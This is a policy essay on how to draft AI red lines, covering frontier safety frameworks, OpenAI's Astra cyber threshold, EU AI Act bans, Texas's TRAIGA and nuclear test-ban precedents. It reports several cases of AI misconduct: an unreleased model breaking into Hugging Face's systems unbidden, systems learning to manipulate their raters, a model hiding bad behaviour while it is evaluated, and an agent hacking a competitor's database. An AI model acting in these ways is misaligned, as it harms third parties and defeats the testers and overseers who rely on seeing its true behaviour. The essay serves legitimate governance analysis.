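The closest thing to an international capability limit so far is a set of voluntary promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This second promise has the form of a red line, although each company sets its own thresholds.

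*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents that 12 companies published afterwards, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

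The detailed findings matter more to a drafter than the totals. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and outsiders often couldn't tell who had the final decision. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which could lower standards across the industry. Some promises became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

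These scores involve judgement, and the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this style of risk management. They assessed whether a commitment appeared on paper, which is weak evidence of its quality or of what the company does. A firm with a vague document may still be careful, but a regulator can only enforce the document. Developers can now use their frameworks to show compliance with the EU's rules, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

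Competition also gives developers a reason to weaken these promises. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. A treaty could remove this excuse if the rivals joined it.

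### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest level

In summer 2026 a model reached one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds for the first time. A model meets the Critical definition for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The 2023 definition required success across "all software projects", which hardly any model could achieve, so the 2025 rewrite made the threshold easier to reach.

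OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent. It was already dealing with an incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

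OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

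OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. Extending these results to "many" critical systems was a judgement, and OpenAI said its conclusion rested on all the evidence together.

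Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

The 2025 framework's instruction for a Critical model was blunter. OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2023 version allowed further development only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to High or below, although it exempted work that improved safety. The 2023 version also included a hypothetical case much like Astra's, in which staff forecast a Critical hacking ability, training stops, and outside auditors check the safeguards before development resumes.

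One can read the episode as a success. The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act before it was certain, and the company spent time and money on precautions. It isolated its training systems, encrypted copies of the model and added monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and there were further filters as a backup. A company with no threshold might have released the model in August with much less protection.

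As a prohibition, however, the threshold stopped very little. OpenAI built the system, kept it and released it within a month. It paused some work but continued other training on a smaller scale. OpenAI itself also decided when the evidence was strong enough, and by the time it announced that Astra had definitely reached Critical, it had already judged the new safeguards sufficient. A strict reader could therefore argue either that OpenAI broke its promise to halt on 7 August or that the duty never applied, and a treaty should not be worded so that both readings are possible.

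Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without a threshold. On 18 August, the company gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident.

The success reading seems right about what OpenAI designed, since "until" makes the halt conditional, not permanent. But a red line with the same wording would be a licensing rule that lets the developer license itself. The part worth copying is the standard of proof. OpenAI acted once it could not rule out the dangerous ability, and a treaty could likewise place the burden of proof on the developer.

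The threshold's future wording is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that threshold. OpenAI had legitimate reasons for a rewrite, since much of the text dated from 2023 and the company had learned a lot about securing its training systems. But a company that can revise its limit just as a model reaches it has made a weaker commitment than a state bound by a treaty.

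### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers, out of 182 invited, whether a limit on automated AI research would work. They held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other industry and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response.

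The interviewees' main objections correspond to the choices involved in drafting a limit. The most basic is that the limit is hard to specify. A line based on a benchmark score is easy to apply but becomes a poorer measure of the danger it is meant to capture, while a line based on "autonomous self-improvement" names the danger but is hard to measure. Some interviewees thought that checking compliance would be extremely difficult or would need unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried about timing, and one argued that an early line could block beneficial work and a late line would be useless.

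Many sceptics wanted transparency instead, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured such measures, although only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Reporting would help a regulator decide where to draw a line, but would not by itself give it the power to stop a company from doing something dangerous.

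The study is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how common they are. The sample wasn't random, only about one in seven of those invited took part, and one researcher developed the coding scheme alone. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That definition fits a trigger like OpenAI's at least as well as it fits a ban. The interviews also took place a year before Astra, when a Critical model was still hypothetical.

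The objection that capability limits are hard to specify is difficult to answer for self-improvement, because there is no agreement on which measurement matters. The objection is weaker for nerve agents, because the harm is familiar and experts can identify the steps where amateurs usually fail, though a test of laboratory troubleshooting is still an imperfect proxy.

### Limiting general ability instead

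All these thresholds share the weakness that a drafter has to know in advance which ability to fear. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way round this. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

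Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A perfect predictor would score 0. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

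Perplexity has one clear advantage over training computation as a proxy for capability. It reflects the improvement when a better algorithm produces a better predictor with fewer operations, which a count of operations does not show.

The score is hard to compare between companies, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in four. A model that treats the word as one token scores 1.39. A model that splits it into two tokens has the same total but averages 0.69 per token, so it appears to have reached Pachocki's window although it predicts no better. Measuring the score per character would fix this. Companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

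OpenAI's leaders broadened the idea on 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They would therefore be successive gates, like OpenAI's own thresholds, but would bind several companies at once. Tying the limits to human ability also lets their definition drift, since people with better AI tools might count as more capable, which would raise the ceiling.

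Even a fair comparison of perplexity scores would miss some dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A strict perplexity limit would give developers a reason to shift effort to the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those skills directly, and each skill would need its own test and pass mark.

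## Writing a ban on uses

A use ban needs no benchmark or pass mark, and its difficulties are closer to those of criminal law. Under the earlier example, "no one" may use an AI system to make or try to make a chemical weapon. To apply that ban, a court would still need to know which acts count as use, whom "no one" includes, what that person must have intended, whether anyone must have come to harm, and who is exempt.

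State of mind is usually the hardest of these choices. Suppose a toxicologist asks a model which tissues a nerve agent damages first. The answer could help a doctor or a poisoner. If the ban depends on *purpose*, a prosecutor must show that the toxicologist wanted a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on a similar test. If *knowledge* is enough, the ban also covers a company that keeps serving a customer after learning what the customer is planning. If *effect* is enough, it also covers a company that did not know its model was helping a poisoner. Each change makes prosecution easier but puts more people who meant no harm at risk of punishment.

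### Article 5, clause by clause

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, bans placing a forbidden system on the EU market, putting one into service and using one. Placing a system on the market means supplying it there for the first time, free or for payment. Putting one into service includes building a system for one's own use. The Act calls the supplier a provider and the person or organisation using the system a deployer, and regulators can fine either.

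Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them. Two more, (ba) and (bb), have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Clause | What the system does | What triggers the ban | Harm required | Places and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
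| (b) | Exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
| (c) | Scores people on social behaviour or personality | Effect: worse treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context | The bad treatment itself | None |
| (d) | Predicts that someone will offend, solely from profiling or personality | Function | None | Exempts support for human assessments based on facts |
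| (e) | Builds face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Function | None | Covers images from the internet or CCTV |
| (f) | Infers emotions | Function | None | Workplaces and education only; exempts medical and safety reasons |
| (g) | Infers race, beliefs, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Function | None | Exempts labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| (h) | Identifies people remotely in real time | Purpose: law enforcement | None | Public spaces only; exempts searches for certain victims, threats and suspects |
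| (ba) | Makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Purpose, or for providers a foreseeable outcome | None beyond the lack of consent | Exempts material made with explicit consent |
| (bb) | Makes child sexual abuse material | Purpose, or for providers a foreseeable outcome | None | Exempts lawful work such as criminal investigation |

A clause based on "function" describes the system's task and applies whatever the user's purpose. An employer who uses software to read workers' emotions breaks clause (f) whether the aim is to treat them more kindly or to find troublemakers. An inspector has to establish only what the software does and where it runs, so these clauses should be among the easiest to enforce.

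Clauses (f) and (h) also name places, so they are partly limits on deployment settings. Outside schools and workplaces, software that infers emotions is "high-risk", which means it is lawful if the provider and deployer meet certain requirements. Clause (h) is narrower still, covering only identification that is live, remote, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. It also bans only the use, so a company may sell the system. For the listed exceptions, the ban works like a licence, because the police may use the system if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves, normally in advance.

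Clause (a) requires much more proof. A regulator has to show that the system used one of the listed techniques, that this seriously impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to. It also has to show a plausible causal link between these steps. A manipulative system that wastes people's time without significantly harming them is lawful under this clause.

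### What the Commission had to clarify

The guidelines take more than 130 pages to explain the eight original clauses. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the clauses authoritatively.

The Act doesn't define "use", and the European Commission reads it to include any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. An employer who uses AI to infer workers' emotions therefore breaks the law even if the provider's contract forbids that use. The provider of a general-purpose system may have no way of knowing that its customer is an employer. The Commission expects such a provider to exclude forbidden uses in its terms and to act if it learns of one, which in effect makes the provider's responsibility depend on what it knows.

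The Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative" is more surprising, because it doesn't require any human to have had that purpose. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it higher scores. Even an implicit objective of distorting behaviour, pursued by the system itself, can count. For example, the clause can cover a wellbeing chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack, even though its provider wanted healthier users.

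On this reading, the word "purposefully" adds little to the ban. A separate condition protects careful providers by excluding merely incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce harm. A court would then have to decide whether the provider had been careless.

The Commission also gives the example of a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, suppresses its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. It says this may be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. Frontier developers worry about this behaviour, so a clause written mainly to protect consumers might apply to their models. The clause fits this case awkwardly, though, because the deceived person would be the tester, and a regulator would have to show that the tester's decision led to the harm.

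"Significant harm" has no numerical threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests weighing severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected. It treats bruises as normally too minor and encouraging self-harm as serious enough. It says that authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are high, but should consider indirect and systemic effects when judging whether harm is significant. Two national courts could therefore both rely on the guidelines and reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

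### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The list changed in 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added clauses (ba) and (bb). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each added a version in March 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the change to a scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament. Less than a year earlier, most member states at a consultation meeting had seen no need to change the list.

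News reports describe the amendment as a ban on "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The European Parliament and Council explain that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. The new clauses could still be mistaken for a capability limit because their opening words refer to "an AI system that generates or manipulates" the material. A further paragraph sets different tests for users and providers.

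For users, it is an ordinary use ban that depends on purpose. It covers someone who sets out to make the material, including by bypassing a lawful tool's safeguards, but not someone who produces an image by accident or edits holiday photographs with a tool that should have had better safeguards.

A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the material. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. This second test is a hybrid, because the ability to make the material is part of the evidence but the offence is supplying that ability without adequate safeguards.

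Suppose a company builds a general image editor, and its testers find that it can undress people in photographs. The company may keep the editor for testing, or release it with filters that reliably stop such requests. If it releases the editor without those filters, it breaks the ban even if no customer has yet made such an image. A regulator could therefore act before there is a victim, which a pure use ban rarely allows.

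The test for safeguards is likely to be the most disputed part. Safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a filter that is adequate now may not be in 2028. The phrase about technical modification matters most for models that people can download. If someone has to retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, the original provider has a good argument that the ban does not cover the result.

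The ban is also weak on home use, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The European Commission says, however, that criminal activity can never be purely personal. Whether the ban covers a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may therefore depend on whether making the image is a crime in the teenager's country.

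### Enforcement so far

The original bans had no enforcement system for their first 18 months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list, notes that the rules on enforcing Article 5 applied only from 2 August 2026. Governments were due to name their national authorities and contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of 27 contact points, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December.

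The law allows companies to be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €700 million.

The deepfake ban's first days show that even a clear prohibition may not be enforced right away. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, likewise found most of the biggest sites accessible in at least two EU countries.

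Regulators need time to shut down an industry, and a site that is still online isn't necessarily breaking the law. It could be lawful if it reliably checked that the person pictured had consented. But the researchers found no meaningful safeguards on the sites still running, and many such businesses can presumably move to a new address faster than an authority can complete an investigation.

The Commission instead used its powers under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to put pressure on larger companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that on the first day it sent information requests to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, asking how the apps reach users and what the companies have done about it. When the people breaking a use ban are numerous and hard to find, the most practical targets may be the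 few companies they depend on. The ban or another law then has to give a regulator power over those companies.

### Intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies much more heavily on intent. It forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. It also bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Its ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies, whereas the EU's also covers companies.

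In the EU, the wellbeing chatbot's provider may be liable because of the chatbot's effect on users and the missing precautions. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that someone developed or deployed the chatbot to incite self-harm, and nobody had that aim.

The Texan rule on sexual deepfakes is narrower still. It covers developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of making or spreading unlawful deepfakes or child abuse material. The rule might cover a site that does nothing else, but it would not cover a general image editor with no safeguards, because the developer can point to the editor's other uses. Under the EU's second test for providers, the same developer is a clear candidate for a fine.

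TRAIGA is more lenient in other ways. A developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A violation that cannot be corrected carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

Under an intent test, developers know in advance what they must not do, and small firms are not responsible for strangers' crimes. Courts in almost every country are used to judging intent, so a treaty with such a test should be fairly easy to adopt. But intent is hard to prove. A company that wants to manipulate people will rarely write this down, and the European Commission notes that such an aim seldom appears in instructions or marketing. The test also gives developers a reason not to investigate how customers use their products, since what they learn could later count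 against them.

### Why the same model can be harmless or dangerous

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main theoretical argument for regulating uses. They argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, for what, and what other defences exist. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The model never sees the link or attachment, and the text it writes may be identical to that of an ordinary business email. A model that refused every request for such text would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for instance in email filters.

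The EU's deepfake ban supports their argument. Whether a realistic nude image is lawful depends on whether the person shown has given explicit consent, which can't be determined from the image itself. The lawmakers also wanted to protect virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations, which use similar technology. A limit on the ability to generate bodies would have restricted these uses and consensual images too. This may help explain why most of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted name uses.

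The argument is less convincing as a reason to rely on use bans alone, since enforcement usually follows harm. Late enforcement is tolerable for fraud, where a court can order repayment. It is much worse for an intimate image that thousands of strangers have copied, and worse still for an engineered disease.

Deterrence is also weakest for the most serious harms. A company that cares only about money will obey a ban if the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine exceeds its gain from breaking the ban. With a one-in-twenty chance of a €35 million fine, the expected cost is €1.75 million, so the company would still profit from a banned use worth €5 million. For ordinary harms, a legislature can raise the fine or hire more inspectors. But an offender can't pay more than they own, and a person planning a mass killing may not care about punishment.

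Supporters of use bans can reply that a well-drafted ban can be breached before any harm occurs. A law can punish attempts and preparation, as the chemical weapons example does. It can also ban both supply and use, and cover harm that is only "reasonably likely", as Article 5 does. These changes improve the ban, but each makes it more like a limit on capabilities or deployment settings, because a regulator who wants to act before the harm has to look at what the system can do or how the provider released it.

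Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also works best when a person decides what happens to the output. A phishing email does no harm until a criminal sends it. An agent with internet access can write the email, find the recipients and send it. Much of the context that they say determines whether a model is safe then consists of the model's own actions.

### When no person intended the act

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without any person wanting it to. If a human employee had deliberately done the same thing, prosecutors could have charged them with a familiar crime.

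A red line might say, "No one may use an AI system to break into another's computer." OpenAI was using an AI system, but not to break into Hugging Face, so under a purpose test no one broke the rule. TRAIGA's intent tests would give the same result. So would a hacking ban modeled on the part of the EU's deepfake ban that applies to users, because that part excludes accidents. Clause (a) of Article 5 does cover systems that act without human intent, but it protects people from manipulation and would not apply to a computer break-in.

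EU law has another gap, because the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. That exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue at length about whether a model that escapes from a test has been "tested" in the real world. A red line meant to cover such incidents should therefore apply during development.

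In its 2026 review, the European Commission considered a member state's suggestion to ban AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage infrastructure or databases. The Commission answered that existing law seemed to cover the risks sufficiently, citing a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems among other laws, but promised to keep watching. The directive's offences require intent, and the proposed ban applies to systems "intended" for malware. Neither would clearly cover a general-purpose model that breaks into a company's systems without anyone instructing it to.

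A drafter could close the gap by making whoever runs a system liable for what it does, whatever they intended. Many legal systems already treat firms that work with explosives this way. The rule is somewhat fair, because the operator profits from the system, can stop it and holds the logs. But it would punish careful developers as well as reckless ones, and it would give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about incidents nobody else had noticed.

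Foreseeability is a better basis for a penalty. A drafter could adapt the EU's test for providers of image tools so that an operator breaks the ban if a break-in was a reasonably foreseeable result of running the system and the operator lacked adequate safeguards. As soon as the operator knew of a break-in, it would have a separate duty to stop the system and report the incident. The first incident of a new kind may go unpunished because nobody foresaw it, which is a serious objection if that incident could be a catastrophe.

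### Whom to hold responsible

Punishing the model would achieve nothing, because it has no money and the developer would retrain it anyway. Deciding whom to hold responsible is easy for an unreleased model, because the same company built it and runs it. It is harder once a customer is involved. Suppose a small business tells an AI agent it has bought to "find our competitor's prices", and the agent breaks into the competitor's database. The business gave a harmless instruction and the developer was not involved in the task, so each can blame the other.

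Article 5 addresses this by giving providers and deployers separate duties. The European Commission says responsibility should take account of who is best placed to prevent the harm. It treats the organisation that decided to use the system as the deployer, not individual employees who follow its procedures. In the example, the developer would have to show that it had trained and tested the agent to stay out of other people's systems. The business would have to show that it had not switched off the protections or ignored warnings. Both would probably escape liability under an approach like TRAIGA's.

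A treaty could sensibly judge individual users by their purpose, and companies that supply systems or run them at scale by what they could foresee. Users can seldom predict what a model will do and should not be prosecuted for results they did not expect, whereas companies can test for bad behaviour and pay for safeguards. If a stranger runs a downloaded copy, however, the developer controlled only the decision to release the model.

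## Writing a limit on where and how a system is deployed

A limit on deployment settings can apply to a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, before anyone has misused a copy and without proof of what a user intended. It can also cover several other deployment conditions, each of which leaves different evidence.

| What the limit names | Example | Evidence | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
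| A function | "No AI system may form part of the chain that authorises a nuclear launch." | Command procedures and software designs, which states keep secret | Keep a person in the chain who always approves |
| A place | "No AI system may run in a nuclear power station's control room." | An inspection of the site | Run the system elsewhere and send in its instructions |
| A class of user | "No company may offer companion chatbots to children." | Age checks and test accounts | Lie about one's age |
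| Vetted access | "Only customers who pass an identity check may use advanced hacking functions." | The provider's account records | Borrow or steal an account |
| Open weights | "No one may publish the weights of a model that fails an agreed safety test." | The download page, which anyone can see | Leak the weights anonymously |
| Internal use | "No developer may use such a model for its own research without a permit." | Computing logs and staff testimony | Call the research testing |
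| A human role | "A person must approve every attack." | Logs, operators' training and the design of their screens | Approve attacks by reflex |

The *Global Call* frames the nuclear rule as a use ban by forbidding states to delegate launch authority. The version in the table instead forbids a way of deploying the system, so a state would breach it by connecting the system, even if nobody ever ordered a launch.

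Outsiders can easily detect a breach of a deployment limit only when the breach is publishing a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a limit on open weights needs an approval step before release. To check most other deployment limits, an inspector needs records that the regulated party holds. Limits on where a system is used, such as the EU's rule on emotion recognition at work, suit cameras better than chatbots, because a model can run in one country and act in another.

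Rules that require a human role are popular with governments, but a rule that names only the role may achieve little. If a system proposes 300 targets an hour to one operator, the operator has 12 seconds to review each, yet a log would still show 300 human approvals. The drafter would also have to specify what the operator must know, how much time they must have for each decision and whether they can refuse without penalty.

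### Banning nuclear tests by environment

Governments have some experience of choosing between a setting limit, a threshold and a total ban, because they wrote all three for nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1996.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, because their seismic signals could resemble those of earthquakes. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded such visits as a cover for spying. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three.

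That July the negotiators left out underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It contains no inspection system because each side could check the other from outside its borders. An atmospheric test scatters radioactive material that another country's aircraft can collect.

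Verification only partly explains the agreement. The treaty also dealt with the harm that voters could see, radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, while letting the armed forces continue to develop weapons. President Kennedy promised his military chiefs an active underground testing programme in return for their support.

Testing moved underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and about three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty benefited public health but did little to slow the arms race.

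A ban on releasing dangerous AI models would probably have a similar effect. It would be relatively easy to agree on and verify, and companies would keep developing the models internally. But the comparison makes internal use look safer than it is. Rock usually contained underground nuclear explosions, whereas the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

The 1963 treaty addresses this problem by banning even underground explosions if they cause radioactive debris to be present outside the testing state's territory. An AI red line could likewise permit internal use only while its effects stay inside the developer's own systems. However, such a clause needs to specify how large an outside effect must be to count as a violation. In January 1965, a Soviet underground explosion threw up a crater, and debris from it reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation,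 the Soviet Union replied that the amount was insignificant, and the matter went no further.

### A threshold and then zero

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Two years later, a companion treaty set the same limit for individual explosions meant for civil engineering, so that a state could not get around the first treaty by claiming that a large weapons test was for digging a canal.

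Engineers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI capability limit could include a similar allowance, but the allowance would be hard to defend if a single breach could cause a catastrophe.

Measuring the yield from abroad was harder. Seismologists infer it from the size of the tremor, but hard rock transmits a stronger signal than soft rock. If magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, and local geology adds 0.4 to the reading, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of about 470. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, relying partly on formulas that independent seismologists thought unsuitable for the Soviet site. The treaty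 entered into force only in December 1990, after each side had agreed to let the other measure large tests at the test site.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It doesn't list environments, set a yield limit or define an explosion. During the talks, the nuclear powers favoured different yield allowances for small experiments before eventually agreeing on zero. The Americans reportedly considered about four pounds of TNT equivalent, the Russians about ten tons and the French a few hundred tons.

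Weapons laboratories still compress plutonium with conventional explosives. The United States interprets the treaty as allowing this if no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. American officials have accused Russia since 2019 of experiments that break this standard. In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, roughly half a million times the yield of a four-pound explosion.

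Removing the number from the rule shifted the argument to the definition. A red line that banned all AI from nuclear command would lead to a similar argument, because its drafters would have to decide whether the ban covered the spam filter on a general's email.

The 1996 treaty is also still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, but eight of them have not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The partial ban took effect two months after the first signatures.

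### Weapons in space and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 limits weapons by place. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the Moon or station them elsewhere in space. It does not cover missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and the American government decided that this did not breach the treaty.

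The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans fixing such weapons to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Submarines may still carry them through the same water. Both treaties were fairly easy to agree on because they left the superpowers' main arsenals alone. They may still have prevented weapons that would have been harder to ban once manufacturers and military services had budgets for them and reasons to defend them. That is an argument for setting AI limits before armed forces come to depend on the systems.

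### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Human control over nuclear launches ought to be an easy limit of this kind to agree on, because no government has said it wants a machine to decide. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no treaty, inspections or penalties behind it.

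In late 2025, more than 110 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution called for human control and oversight of such systems. The United States and Russia were among the small minority that voted against it. A government can accept the principle of human control and still refuse to let other states discuss how its command system works.

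Neither text defines control or specifies where the decision begins. An AI system might classify a radar signal as an incoming attack, estimate how many minutes remain and recommend one response. A president who then orders a launch has formally made the decision, but the system has determined almost everything the president knows about the supposed attack. The rule Guterres asked for leaves the same gap because it concerns only the decision to use the weapons. Xinhua reported that he also gave a broader warning, calling the potential integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", which covers radar analysis and communications too.

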